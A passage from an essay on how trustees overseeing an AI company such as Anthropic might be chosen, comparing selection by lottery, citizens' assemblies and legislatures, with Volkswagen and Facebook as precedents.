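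A trustee chosen by lot would owe nothing to the founders or the other trustees. But a body of five is too small for random selection to make it representative. If all five were randomly chosen Americans, a group that makes up 20% of the population would have no member about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In an assembly of 100, the chance of that is practically zero. Trustees also serve longer than jurors and judge candidates for a company's board, so a newcomer might depend heavily on the company's staff for advice. A minority of randomly chosen members, serving alongside experienced ones, could still ask awkward questions, but the others could outvote them.

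A citizens' assembly of 100 or more people could interview candidates and choose a qualified trustee. This solves the problem of numbers and reduces the problem of expertise. It leaves open who would pay for the assembly and draw up the shortlist. A company that did both could get the trustee it wanted. Someone, perhaps a new assembly each year, would also need the power to remove a bad trustee after the original assembly disbanded. The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection, that giving such groups the final decision requires everyone else to defer to people they did not choose and cannot vote out. Her objection is stronger against an assembly that writes laws than against one that chooses a trustee whom four other trustees would otherwise have picked.

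A legislature, a court or an international organisation could appoint trustees and give them a clearer mandate than any lottery could. Volkswagen is a partial precedent, since the German state of Lower Saxony holds about 20% of the votes and can appoint two members of the supervisory board. The state has used its influence to protect local jobs, but its presence didn't prevent the company from cheating on diesel emissions tests, which became public in 2015. Official appointees may also serve whoever is in office. If the Trump administration had chosen Anthropic's trustees, it could have used them in February 2026 to push for directors who would accept its military terms. Splitting the appointments between bodies, or requiring a two-thirds vote in a legislature, would reduce that risk, though a divided legislature might leave the seats empty.

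Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders have each proposed giving Americans a financial stake in AI companies. In Mother Jones's *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), B Cavello of the Aspen Institute said this was not where to focus, and preferred open-source AI that communities could build and control. Public shareholdings would give people money but no say unless the shares carried votes. Voting shares might do more, but at Anthropic the founders would still control just over half the general votes.

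All these designs share a weakness that Facebook's users discovered: a company that voluntarily gives the public a role can usually take it away. A legislature could make the role permanent by law. But the same law could also set the standard for releasing dangerous models, and publicly chosen trustees would then matter mainly for the decisions the law left open.
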